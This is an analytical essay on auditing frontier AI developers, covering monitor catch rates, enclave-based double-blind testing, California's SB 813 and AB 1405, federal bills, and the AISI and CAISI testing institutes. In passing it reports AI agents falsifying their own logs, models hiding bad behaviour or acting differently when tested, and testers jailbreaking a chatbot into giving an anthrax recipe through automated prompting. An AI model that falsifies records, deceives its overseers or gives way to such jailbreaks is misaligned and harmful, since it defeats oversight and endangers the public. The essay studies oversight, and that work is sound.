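The auditors first have to find out what the claim means. "Most" could cover unsafe actions by all the company's agents or only by those it sells, and "catches" could mean blocking an action or noticing it a week later. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers' claims are often too vague to verify. Developers themselves may not know how well their checks work. Anthropic wrote of its checks on training environments that it had "not quantified the effectiveness of this evaluation pipeline", as MINT Research noted. The two sides could agree, for example, that the claim means the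 monitor flags more than half of the unsafe actions by all the company's agents within an hour.

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors stage 200 unsafe actions on a test system and the monitor flags 180 of them, a catch rate of 90%. The rate could be lower for real agents, which may misbehave in ways the auditors didn't think of.

In an AAL-2 audit, the auditors also examine the logs. Last month the monitor correctly flagged 900 unsafe actions and let 10 million other actions pass. The auditors draw 10,000 of those 10 million at random and find that two were unsafe. At that rate, the monitor missed about 2,000 unsafe actions, so it caught roughly 900 out of 2,900, or 31%.

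Two unsafe actions are too few to support a firm conclusion, however. At the usual 95% confidence level, the monitor could have missed between about 240 and 7,200 unsafe actions, which puts its catch rate between 79% and 11%. The developer might still be right. The auditors therefore draw 100,000 actions and find 20 unsafe ones. Now the number of misses is probably between 1,200 and 3,100, the catch rate is between 23% and 43%, and the developer's claim is false. At two minutes per action, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read that sample.

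AAL-3 auditors would also ask which agents the monitor doesn't cover. If the company's computing records show that monitored agents account for only 70% of the computing power used by all agents, even a monitor with a true catch rate of 90% might catch only 63% of unsafe actions overall. That figure assumes that unsafe actions occur evenly across agents. The real figure could be lower, since researchers may well exempt their most experimental agents. Auditors who stayed on would also notice if someone made the monitor less sensitive the following week.

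All of these calculations fail if the logs are wrong. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records in July, so this is a real risk even at an honest company. AAL-4 auditors would want the logs kept on separate hardware, where neither the agents nor the staff could alter them unnoticed, and would have a team try to defeat both the monitor and the logs.

### Security on both sides

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets, or that a spy could steal the weights through an auditor's laptop. Auditors worry that if they send their test questions to a developer, it could train its next model on them and make the test worthless.

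Some existing practices can help protect developers' secrets during an audit. Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers, often in closed rooms or to a small team under a strict contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on its laptops, and that the developer divide the most sensitive material among several auditors.

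There is now a technical answer too, at least for testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which AVERI tested one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run. Google then put the encrypted model, and AVERI the encrypted questions, into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer. The hardware verified that only the approved code was running. AVERI never saw the weights, and Google never saw the questions. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that an earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, used only public material, including the old model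 GPT-2. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software for both trials.

In the trial, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the proof that the enclave was genuine, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model they tested fitted on a single chip, but the largest models do not. The partners published the method but no safety scores. Sealing the computer should add less than 5% to the computing bill, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

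This answers much of the security objection to tests, but an enclave does little for the rest of an audit. People will still have to interview engineers, read documents and judge whether memos are honest, so the developer will have to rely on contracts and background checks to protect its secrets.

### People and money

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety testing of frontier AI. At the start of 2026 they put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. They think this workforce is probably large enough for broad coverage at the lower levels if universities and existing audit firms help, but far too small for AAL-4 everywhere.

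They propose an accreditation program for auditors, with extra certificates in fields such as biosecurity, but do not estimate how long it would take to train one. That depends largely on the recruit's background, since a security tester or a doctoral student in machine learning already has many of the skills. Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that he imagined "dream teams" drawn from accounting, cybersecurity, AI safety groups and universities. Kahn pointed out that the companies under audit can hire these people away with better pay. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that hiring is the main limit on METR's work, and that AI companies' soaring pay makes METR's fundraising matter more.

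The nonprofits' budgets are small by the standards of the industry they watch:

| Organization | Published money | What it takes from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026, toward $13 million for 14 staff over two years | Free use of models, and gifts from employees below executive rank |
| METR | Operating budget of about $8.2 million, reported in 2025 | Free use of models, but no gifts from frontier companies' employees |

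The figure for METR comes from a charity-data page, Impala Digital's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, and is probably out of date, since METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes substantial hiring. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and runs benchmarks, is funded mostly by grants and donations, but it also has funding or contracts from large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, and no single donor provides most of its funding, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*. It does not plan to become a regular auditor.

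AVERI's target works out at about $460,000 per employee per year, including overheads. At that rate, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would pay for a little over two people for a year, before any computing costs. Reading the 100,000 agent actions in the example by hand would use about $770,000 of the $1 million. Auditors will therefore have to give most of the reading to AI models, with all the faults that METR's investigators found when they did the same.

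Computing is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues do not separate it from staff costs in their estimates, but METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of model credits at OpenAI, enough to pay for a typical AAL-1 audit. The estimates may well be too low for any audit that involves reading large numbers of agent records.

Even so, large developers can afford it. From 2028, an Illinois law will require yearly outside audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered about 0.2% of its revenue. The expense would be harder to bear for a startup with a capable model and hardly any sales, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some might drop a product to avoid it. For a large developer, the time an audit takes from its busiest engineers probably matters more than the fee.

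### Legal protection for outsiders

Some useful tests work only if the company doesn't know about them. For example, a researcher can't find out whether a developer would normally notice a harmful task split across several accounts if the developer is expecting the test. But such a test usually breaks the terms of use, so the company could close the researcher's accounts or sue.

Auditors with a contract face a different danger, which is that the developer might sue them if a critical report lowers its share price. An auditor's entire fee would not cover the legal costs. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors would therefore turn down the riskiest systems, where outsiders are most useful.

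They want legislators to create a safe harbor for good-faith testing. It would protect researchers from lawsuits and account closures if they disclosed their findings responsibly and did not take or misuse sensitive information. Without waiting for a law, developers could publish permission to test and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who report security holes. The weakness of such a promise is that the company can presumably change it.

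A safe harbor for auditors also needs limits. If it protected a careless auditor, and the developer could cite the clean audit in its own defense, a victim might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues are wary of this and of the liability-washing that The Future Society warned about.

### Smaller versions of the idea

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, sees a narrower role for outsiders. It treats third-party assessment mainly as a supplement to a developer's own testing, useful for confirming a result or supplying expertise the company lacks. The developer would still decide which questions to put to outsiders. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but it would not show whether the company ignored the result.

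In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues at GovAI, an AI policy research group, set out a different option, the third-party compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its safety framework. These frameworks, which most leading developers have published, say which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions. The group described minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review, which differ in such things as who the reviewers are, what they may see and how much they publish. They warned that reviews could create security risks, add costs and damage a company's reputation, though they thought practices from other industries could reduce all three problems. Homewood and Brundage worked on both papers, so the two proposals are hardly in competition.

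A compliance review has the advantage of using a standard that already exists. There is no agreed set of criteria for judging a frontier developer as a whole, and writing one could take years. But the company wrote the standard it is reviewed against, and Brundage and colleagues observe that safety frameworks often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk. Like Goodman, they want auditors to apply outside criteria as well.

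The most serious objection, which applies to every version, is that an audit can give false assurance. Financial auditors have a long history of missing deliberate fraud, as they did at Enron and Wirecard. They promise only reasonable assurance, while much of the public believes an audit guarantees honest accounts. An AI developer with an AAL-1 audit could truthfully advertise that independent experts had examined its model and found no serious problem, and few customers would ask what the experts had been unable to see.

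Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, its assurance level and the conditions under which it stops being valid. This would help regulators and insurers, who read these reports, but it would help everyone else less unless the developer also had to state the assurance level and exclusions wherever it mentioned the audit.

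## California's scheme for certifying independent verifiers

An assurance level means little if anyone can claim to be an auditor. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws governing AI auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. AB 1405 covers AI auditors in general, creating a public register and setting rules of conduct.

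### What the state has to do

The enacted text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is under 1,700 words long. It puts the Government Operations Agency, whose responsibilities include the state's technology and purchasing, in charge of the scheme. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish application requirements for independent verification organizations (IVOs), criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending or removing them.

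An applicant must show its qualifications and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. In setting the criteria, the agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it examines. The removal procedures must cover auditors who ignore appropriate standards, make material misrepresentations, have conflicts of interest, keep poor records or have cybersecurity lapses. They must also cover any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence.

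The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature. But the law sets no deadline for designating the first independent verification organization.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first report can't arrive before 2029. The reports must summarize the IVO's standards and methods, and describe changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. They do not have to include what the IVO found at any company, so legislators may not learn from them whether any model failed an examination.

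AB 1405 will take even longer to have an effect. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2029, to open the register. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which SB 813 defines as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

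### What no developer has to do

No developer has to hire an IVO. SB 813 states that an audit is not a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. The bill also gives IVOs no right to see documents, question staff or test models. An IVO will get only the access it can negotiate, as METR did at OpenAI.

In a negligence suit, the law treats an audit done under a standard identified through the California process as relevant but not conclusive. If the hospital whose records an AI agent wiped sued the developer, the developer could offer a favorable audit of the agent as evidence of care. The hospital might answer that the auditors had never tested the agent on medical files. A critical audit would help the hospital, especially if the developer had ignored it, so a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to avoid the toughest auditors.

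This clause probably changes little, since courts can already weigh such evidence. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still objected that the clause could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". Such an expectation would be one of the law's better effects, because a developer that had refused every audit would have to explain why to a jury.

California ended up with a voluntary scheme after several attempts at a compulsory one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists bills that lost their audit requirements in the Legislature, including SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. Industry groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no settled standards and no way to discipline a bad auditor. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding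 who may audit and by what rules. On this view, SB 813 is a first step, and a later legislature can require audits once there are qualified auditors.

### How the bill shrank

The 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers broad protection from liability if they had their AI models certified. The attorney general would have approved private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify the models. While a certificate lasted, nobody who built or used the model would have been liable for injuries or property damage it caused, unless they had done wrong on purpose.

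CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions and committee analyses. In one analysis, Senate committee staff imagined a company that buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and deploys its cars anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the bill's immunity prevents the family from suing either the company or the developer. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. By January 2026 he had dropped the presumption too.

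| Version | Who would run the scheme | What an audited developer would get in court | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Attorney general | Immunity except for intentional misconduct | No fee power yet |
| Amended in spring 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption of due care | Fees from the verifiers |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Nothing | Fees from the verifiers |
| July 2026 | A seven-member commission that would also write safety standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | No fees; costs likely in the tens of millions of dollars |
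| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | No fees and no appropriation; cost "Unknown" |

The bill drew opposition from groups that otherwise had little in common. In January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed among the opponents the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue businesses. The consumer attorneys had objected to the liability shield, and business groups had objected to a separate set of standards for California. McNerney dropped the shield and, in the last weeks of August, the commission. The Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6, and the Senate agreed to the changes 37 to 0.

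The loss of the commission matters more than the loss of the shield, because California will now choose IVOs without having settled the standards they will apply. The July version would have had the commission write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for safety. Under the final law, the agency must consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, and the working groups will help identify suitable ones, but no state body has to write any.

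### The price of a register

Nobody has published a useful estimate of what SB 813 will cost. In early August, the Assembly's appropriations staff expected ongoing costs "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars" for the commission, its experts, its offices and the rulemaking. A week later, the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill after removing a clause that tied it to the passage of AB 1405 (*Suspense File Hearing*, 2026). The bill later dropped the commission, and the last Assembly analysis lists the cost as "Unknown". The last Senate analysis still repeated an earlier estimate of about $10,500 in staff time per day in court for lawsuits under the abandoned presumption of due care.

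The final SB 813 provides no funding and gives the agency no power to charge IVOs fees, so the agency will have to fit the work into its existing budget or ask for more money.

AB 1405 has a better cost estimate. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The money would pay for a website, staff, handling complaints and coordinating with enforcers. The law lets the agency charge registered auditors an annual fee. If fees had to cover the whole estimate, 50 auditors would each pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while 1,000 would each pay $5,000 to $10,000. The register is open to auditors of every kind of AI, so a large number might eventually sign up. But in the early years, either taxpayers will have to subsidize the register or the fee will drive away small nonprofits.

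### The federal draft

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed to make the same kind of audit compulsory. They published their bill, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to staff and unredacted records. CAISI, the federal testing body, would have licensed the IVOs, received their results and referred suspected violations to the attorney general.

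| | California's SB 813 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an IVO? | No | Yes, twice a year |
| Right of access | None | Unredacted materials, personnel and records |
| Who receives the findings | Whoever the contract names | The federal government |
| What can follow | Use as evidence in a lawsuit | Referral to the attorney general |

The draft made its own concessions to industry. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that it would have restricted state regulation for three years. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the draft would also have shielded the IVOs from liability. The main risk to a careless verifier would then have been losing its license.

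The Great American AI Act is still a draft, but on July 23 its sponsors introduced the part about frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Instead of twice-yearly compliance audits, the new bill would require annual ones for developers that had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

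That bill hasn't advanced far either. One of its supporters, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's revised version has not passed either.

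### A race to the top or the bottom

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, contributed much to the idea of licensed private verifiers. It argues that verifiers can update their methods as fast as the technology changes, whereas tests that a legislature wrote into law would stay the same. Experts would set the criteria. Companies that earned a verifier's approval would gain an advantage over rivals that hadn't, which Fathom calls "a race to the top". Other states could recognize a verifier that California had approved, much as they recognize professional licenses. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke the license of any that proved unreliable.

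Anthropic also supported SB 813 and described independent evaluation as a way to "check the homework" of developers. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't put detailed technical standards into law.

The argument about speed is good, because California's agency has more than 15 months to publish criteria for choosing verifiers, and a test of hacking ability can become useless sooner. Fathom's comparisons are weaker. It cites the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for American companies but doesn't audit them. The board is therefore a precedent for letting experts write standards, but it doesn't support letting companies choose among competing examiners.

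In 2025, Senate committee staff warned that competition could instead cause "a race to the bottom", in which verifiers lower their standards to attract clients. They doubted that the attorney general could monitor verifiers closely enough, and under that version of the bill verifiers faced no penalty except losing their designation. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and two allied groups objected to giving private bodies a public function at all. They also doubted that any existing American organization, except perhaps Fathom itself, could meet the bill's original qualifications.

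Whether verifiers compete to be strict or lenient depends largely on what customers can see. If a hospital could tell a strict verifier from a lenient one, a developer would benefit from choosing the strict one. But SB 813 doesn't require verifiers to publish their findings, and a customer who knows only that a model has an IVO's approval will treat all IVOs alike. It would then make sense for a developer to choose the cheapest and most lenient IVO. The critics seem to have the stronger argument unless the agency makes verifiers disclose much more.

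### Testing the payment rule

SB 813's main protection against lenient verifiers is a rule about fees. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Legislators added this rule late, after the August 24 version had defined an IVO as free of any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Two days later, they had removed "financial" from that list and added the permission to accept payment.

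The rule prevents the crudest kinds of corruption, such as a bonus for a clean report or an excessively generous fee. But it will be hard to apply to frontier developers, because there are too few buyers and sellers of audits to establish a market rate. Audits also vary so much in depth that a wide range of fees could pass as reasonable. The law doesn't mention free computing credits, like those METR's investigators accepted from OpenAI.

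The larger problem is that verifiers want their clients to renew. Suppose a verifier charges a client $1 million for an annual audit and makes $200,000 in profit. The client will stay for four more years after a mild report but leave after a harsh one. If the client deserves a harsh report, writing it will cost the verifier $800,000 in future profit, even though no contract links its pay to the result.

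The verifier also risks losing its designation, and therefore all its clients, if the state catches it being lenient. With ten such clients, it has $8 million of future profit to lose, so honesty is the better choice if the chance of detection is above 10%. With two clients, it has only $1.6 million to lose, and the chance must be above 50%. In general, with *n* equal clients, the chance of detection must be above 1/*n*. There are only about five frontier labs to audit, so a specialist verifier will never have many clients and will have unusually strong reasons to please each one.

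A job offer can influence an auditor as much as a fee can. The 2025 version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The Legislature's summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company being audited while the audit is under way.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and send the results to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors.

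The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Auditing stayed the same for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

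Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from their chimneys, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They became more truthful about plants in the new scheme but kept misreporting the others, so it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent people.

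Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

California's payment rule probably wouldn't have fixed the old system in Gujarat. A plant that disliked an honest auditor could hire another the following year, so it didn't need a contract that rewarded false readings. The researchers introduced most of their changes together, so the experiment can't show which did the most good. But three of the changes have no equivalent in SB 813, which lets the company choose its auditor and pay it directly, and doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's tests.

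### From 473 plants to five developers

The basic lesson about incentives should apply to AI auditors, who also need to earn a living. Parts of the remedy would work well for AI audits too. A central fund could pay for a $1 million audit of each of five developers, plus a full repeat of one audit chosen at random, for $6 million a year, or $1.2 million per developer. A second team could rerun a test for hacking ability or reread a sample of an agent's logs, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated a chimney reading.

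Other parts of an AI audit can't be checked against a physical measurement such as a chimney reading. Two competent teams could interview the same engineers and honestly disagree about whether managers listen to the safety staff. Paying auditors for agreement with a second team could encourage them to write whatever they expected that team to write.

Random assignment would also be less effective with so few companies. If four verifiers shared five developers, each verifier would expect to be assigned to every developer again before long, and might want to stay on good terms with them. Developers would object to sharing their most valuable secrets with a verifier they hadn't chosen, though random assignment could be limited to verifiers whose security they had already approved.

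The most important difference is that Gujarat's audits were compulsory and the reports went to a regulator that could punish polluters, so an honest report gave a plant a reason to clean up. An IVO in California may give an equally honest report to a developer that is free to ignore it and hire nobody next time. Better payment rules could make IVO reports more truthful, but there is no good reason to expect them to reduce risk by as much as the Gujarat scheme reduced pollution.

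The agency can still improve on the statute, because the criteria in SB 813 are a minimum and include ensuring that financial relationships do not affect a verifier's judgment. The FRONTIER Act has a rule worth copying, under which an IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not made the repairs it recommended. California's grounds for removal include no rule this direct, although a verifier that missed something obvious could presumably lose its designation for incompetence.

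The agency could also make each verifier disclose its clients, its fees and any client that dropped it after a critical report, which would expose some attempts to shop for a lenient verifier. The agency could limit how much of a verifier's income comes from one company, but with five possible clients, a firm that does only frontier audits must get at least 20% of its income from its largest client. Outside funding would help more. Anthropic's policy proposal, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests government grants or a pooled fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. SB 813 provides neither, so developers would have to start a pool themselves by agreeing to pay for auditors they couldn't choose.

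## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

A government can test models itself instead of relying on auditors who need to please their clients. Britain does this through the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund both, so neither has to win a developer's business. But neither can punish a developer for a bad result or make it hand over a model. The US government got two developers to change their releases in June 2026, but by other means.

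### Money and staff

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, how quickly AI was advancing. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies who study cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behavior. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), includes CAISI's budget.

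| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, as of May 2026 | $11.0 million in fiscal 2026; request of $28.0 million for fiscal 2027 |
| All staff | About 250 in August 2025 | No figure in the budget presentation |
| Technical staff | About 90 in August 2025, later more than 100 | No figure in the budget presentation |
| Top pay below senior leaders | £145,000 (about $195,000) | No figure in the budget presentation |
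| Computing | "Substantial", with no amount given | No amount given; Anthropic has promised some of its own |
| Legal basis | No statute; voluntary cooperation by developers | No statute of its own; agreements with developers |

The British staff figures for 2025 come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the later count of technical staff comes from the AI Security Institute. The New York Times gave a total of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but that figure probably covers only the technical staff.

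The newspaper did not say how many years the £360 million covers. Even if the money had to last a decade, AISI would have about $48 million a year, more than four times CAISI's budget. AISI's initial £100 million was over twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million.

CAISI's budget is closer to METR's. The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million rather than $11 million, and considers even that too small. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January that it could use more money. The administration then asked for an extra $17 million for CAISI, in a budget that would cut NIST's laboratory programs overall by about $115 million. The increase would bring an $11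 million budget to $28 million. At the $460,000 per employee that the auditing institute AVERI budgets for itself, $11 million would pay for about 24 people and $28 million for about 61.

Technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, so AISI can't compete on salary. But it pays more than most of the civil service, and it can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Some recruits have given up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what they call a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic but sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value has since risen more than 200-fold.

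The cost of computing may limit the institutes as much as salaries do. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that fails to break into a network with $100 worth of computing might succeed with $10,000 worth, and a criminal group or a foreign government could afford the larger amount. One inquiry using as much computing as METR's investigators did at OpenAI would take almost 4% of CAISI's annual budget. Anthropic has offered the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. That would help, but it would make CAISI rely on a company it tests.

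### From agreement to report

A test starts with an agreement, because no law requires the developer to take part. CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed on May 5, 2026. Their agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

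The developer then gives the testers access to the model. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access. For future models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic has promised to give American testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and to have engineers work with them.

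The testers want to know what a model could do for an attacker. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster.

They also test whether an ordinary user could get that help despite the safeguards. The New York Times watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

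AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can change the safeguards before criminals discover the same weakness. The institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix what it finds, report back, and "actually strengthen their system with us". The fixes clearly aren't permanent, since AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. Still, AISI influences developers without the power to demand anything of them, and this probably depends on developers finding the testers useful.

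After testing a model, AISI decides what to publish. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. However, it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Some secrecy makes sense, since a full report on the anthrax test would include a way to get the recipe. But secrecy also means the public can't check whether a developer fixed the problems AISI found.

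In the United States, officials above the testers may decide whether findings are published. In a June 26 letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). He called for it to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). NIST's website has a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, so any such order may have been aimed mainly at American models. A testing body that reported only on foreign companies would do little to hold domestic ones accountable.

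### What the testers can't see

AISI gets no information about how developers train the leading models, so its staff could miss the problem that worries Apollo Research, in which training gradually teaches a model to hide its bad behavior. AISI does study whether models notice they are being tested and behave differently, but without training records it has to infer this from the finished model.

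Testers also have little time before a launch. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. They found no general way around the safeguards, but within three days of the launch the US government had a report from Amazon researchers describing a narrow one.

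A developer can also stop cooperating. It would have to explain itself to a government that may be a customer, but AISI could not make it continue, and any access CAISI has under a voluntary agreement depends on that agreement continuing. AISI faces a further risk because the leading Western developers are American and the US government can restrict what they share abroad.

### The June order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency would develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order required the agencies to consult NIST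 but did not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five developers.

Under the executive order, a participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* described this as 30 days before public release, but the release to partners could come well before the public launch. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

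The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or any other requirement for government permission to release a model. It also includes a standard clause saying that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order to claim that the government had treated it unfairly.

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was final but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House still hadn't published it by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still secret a month later, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it would prevent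 developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could limit the British AISI's access to those models.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

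On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Its terms also covered AISI's British staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had previously asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic had resisted.

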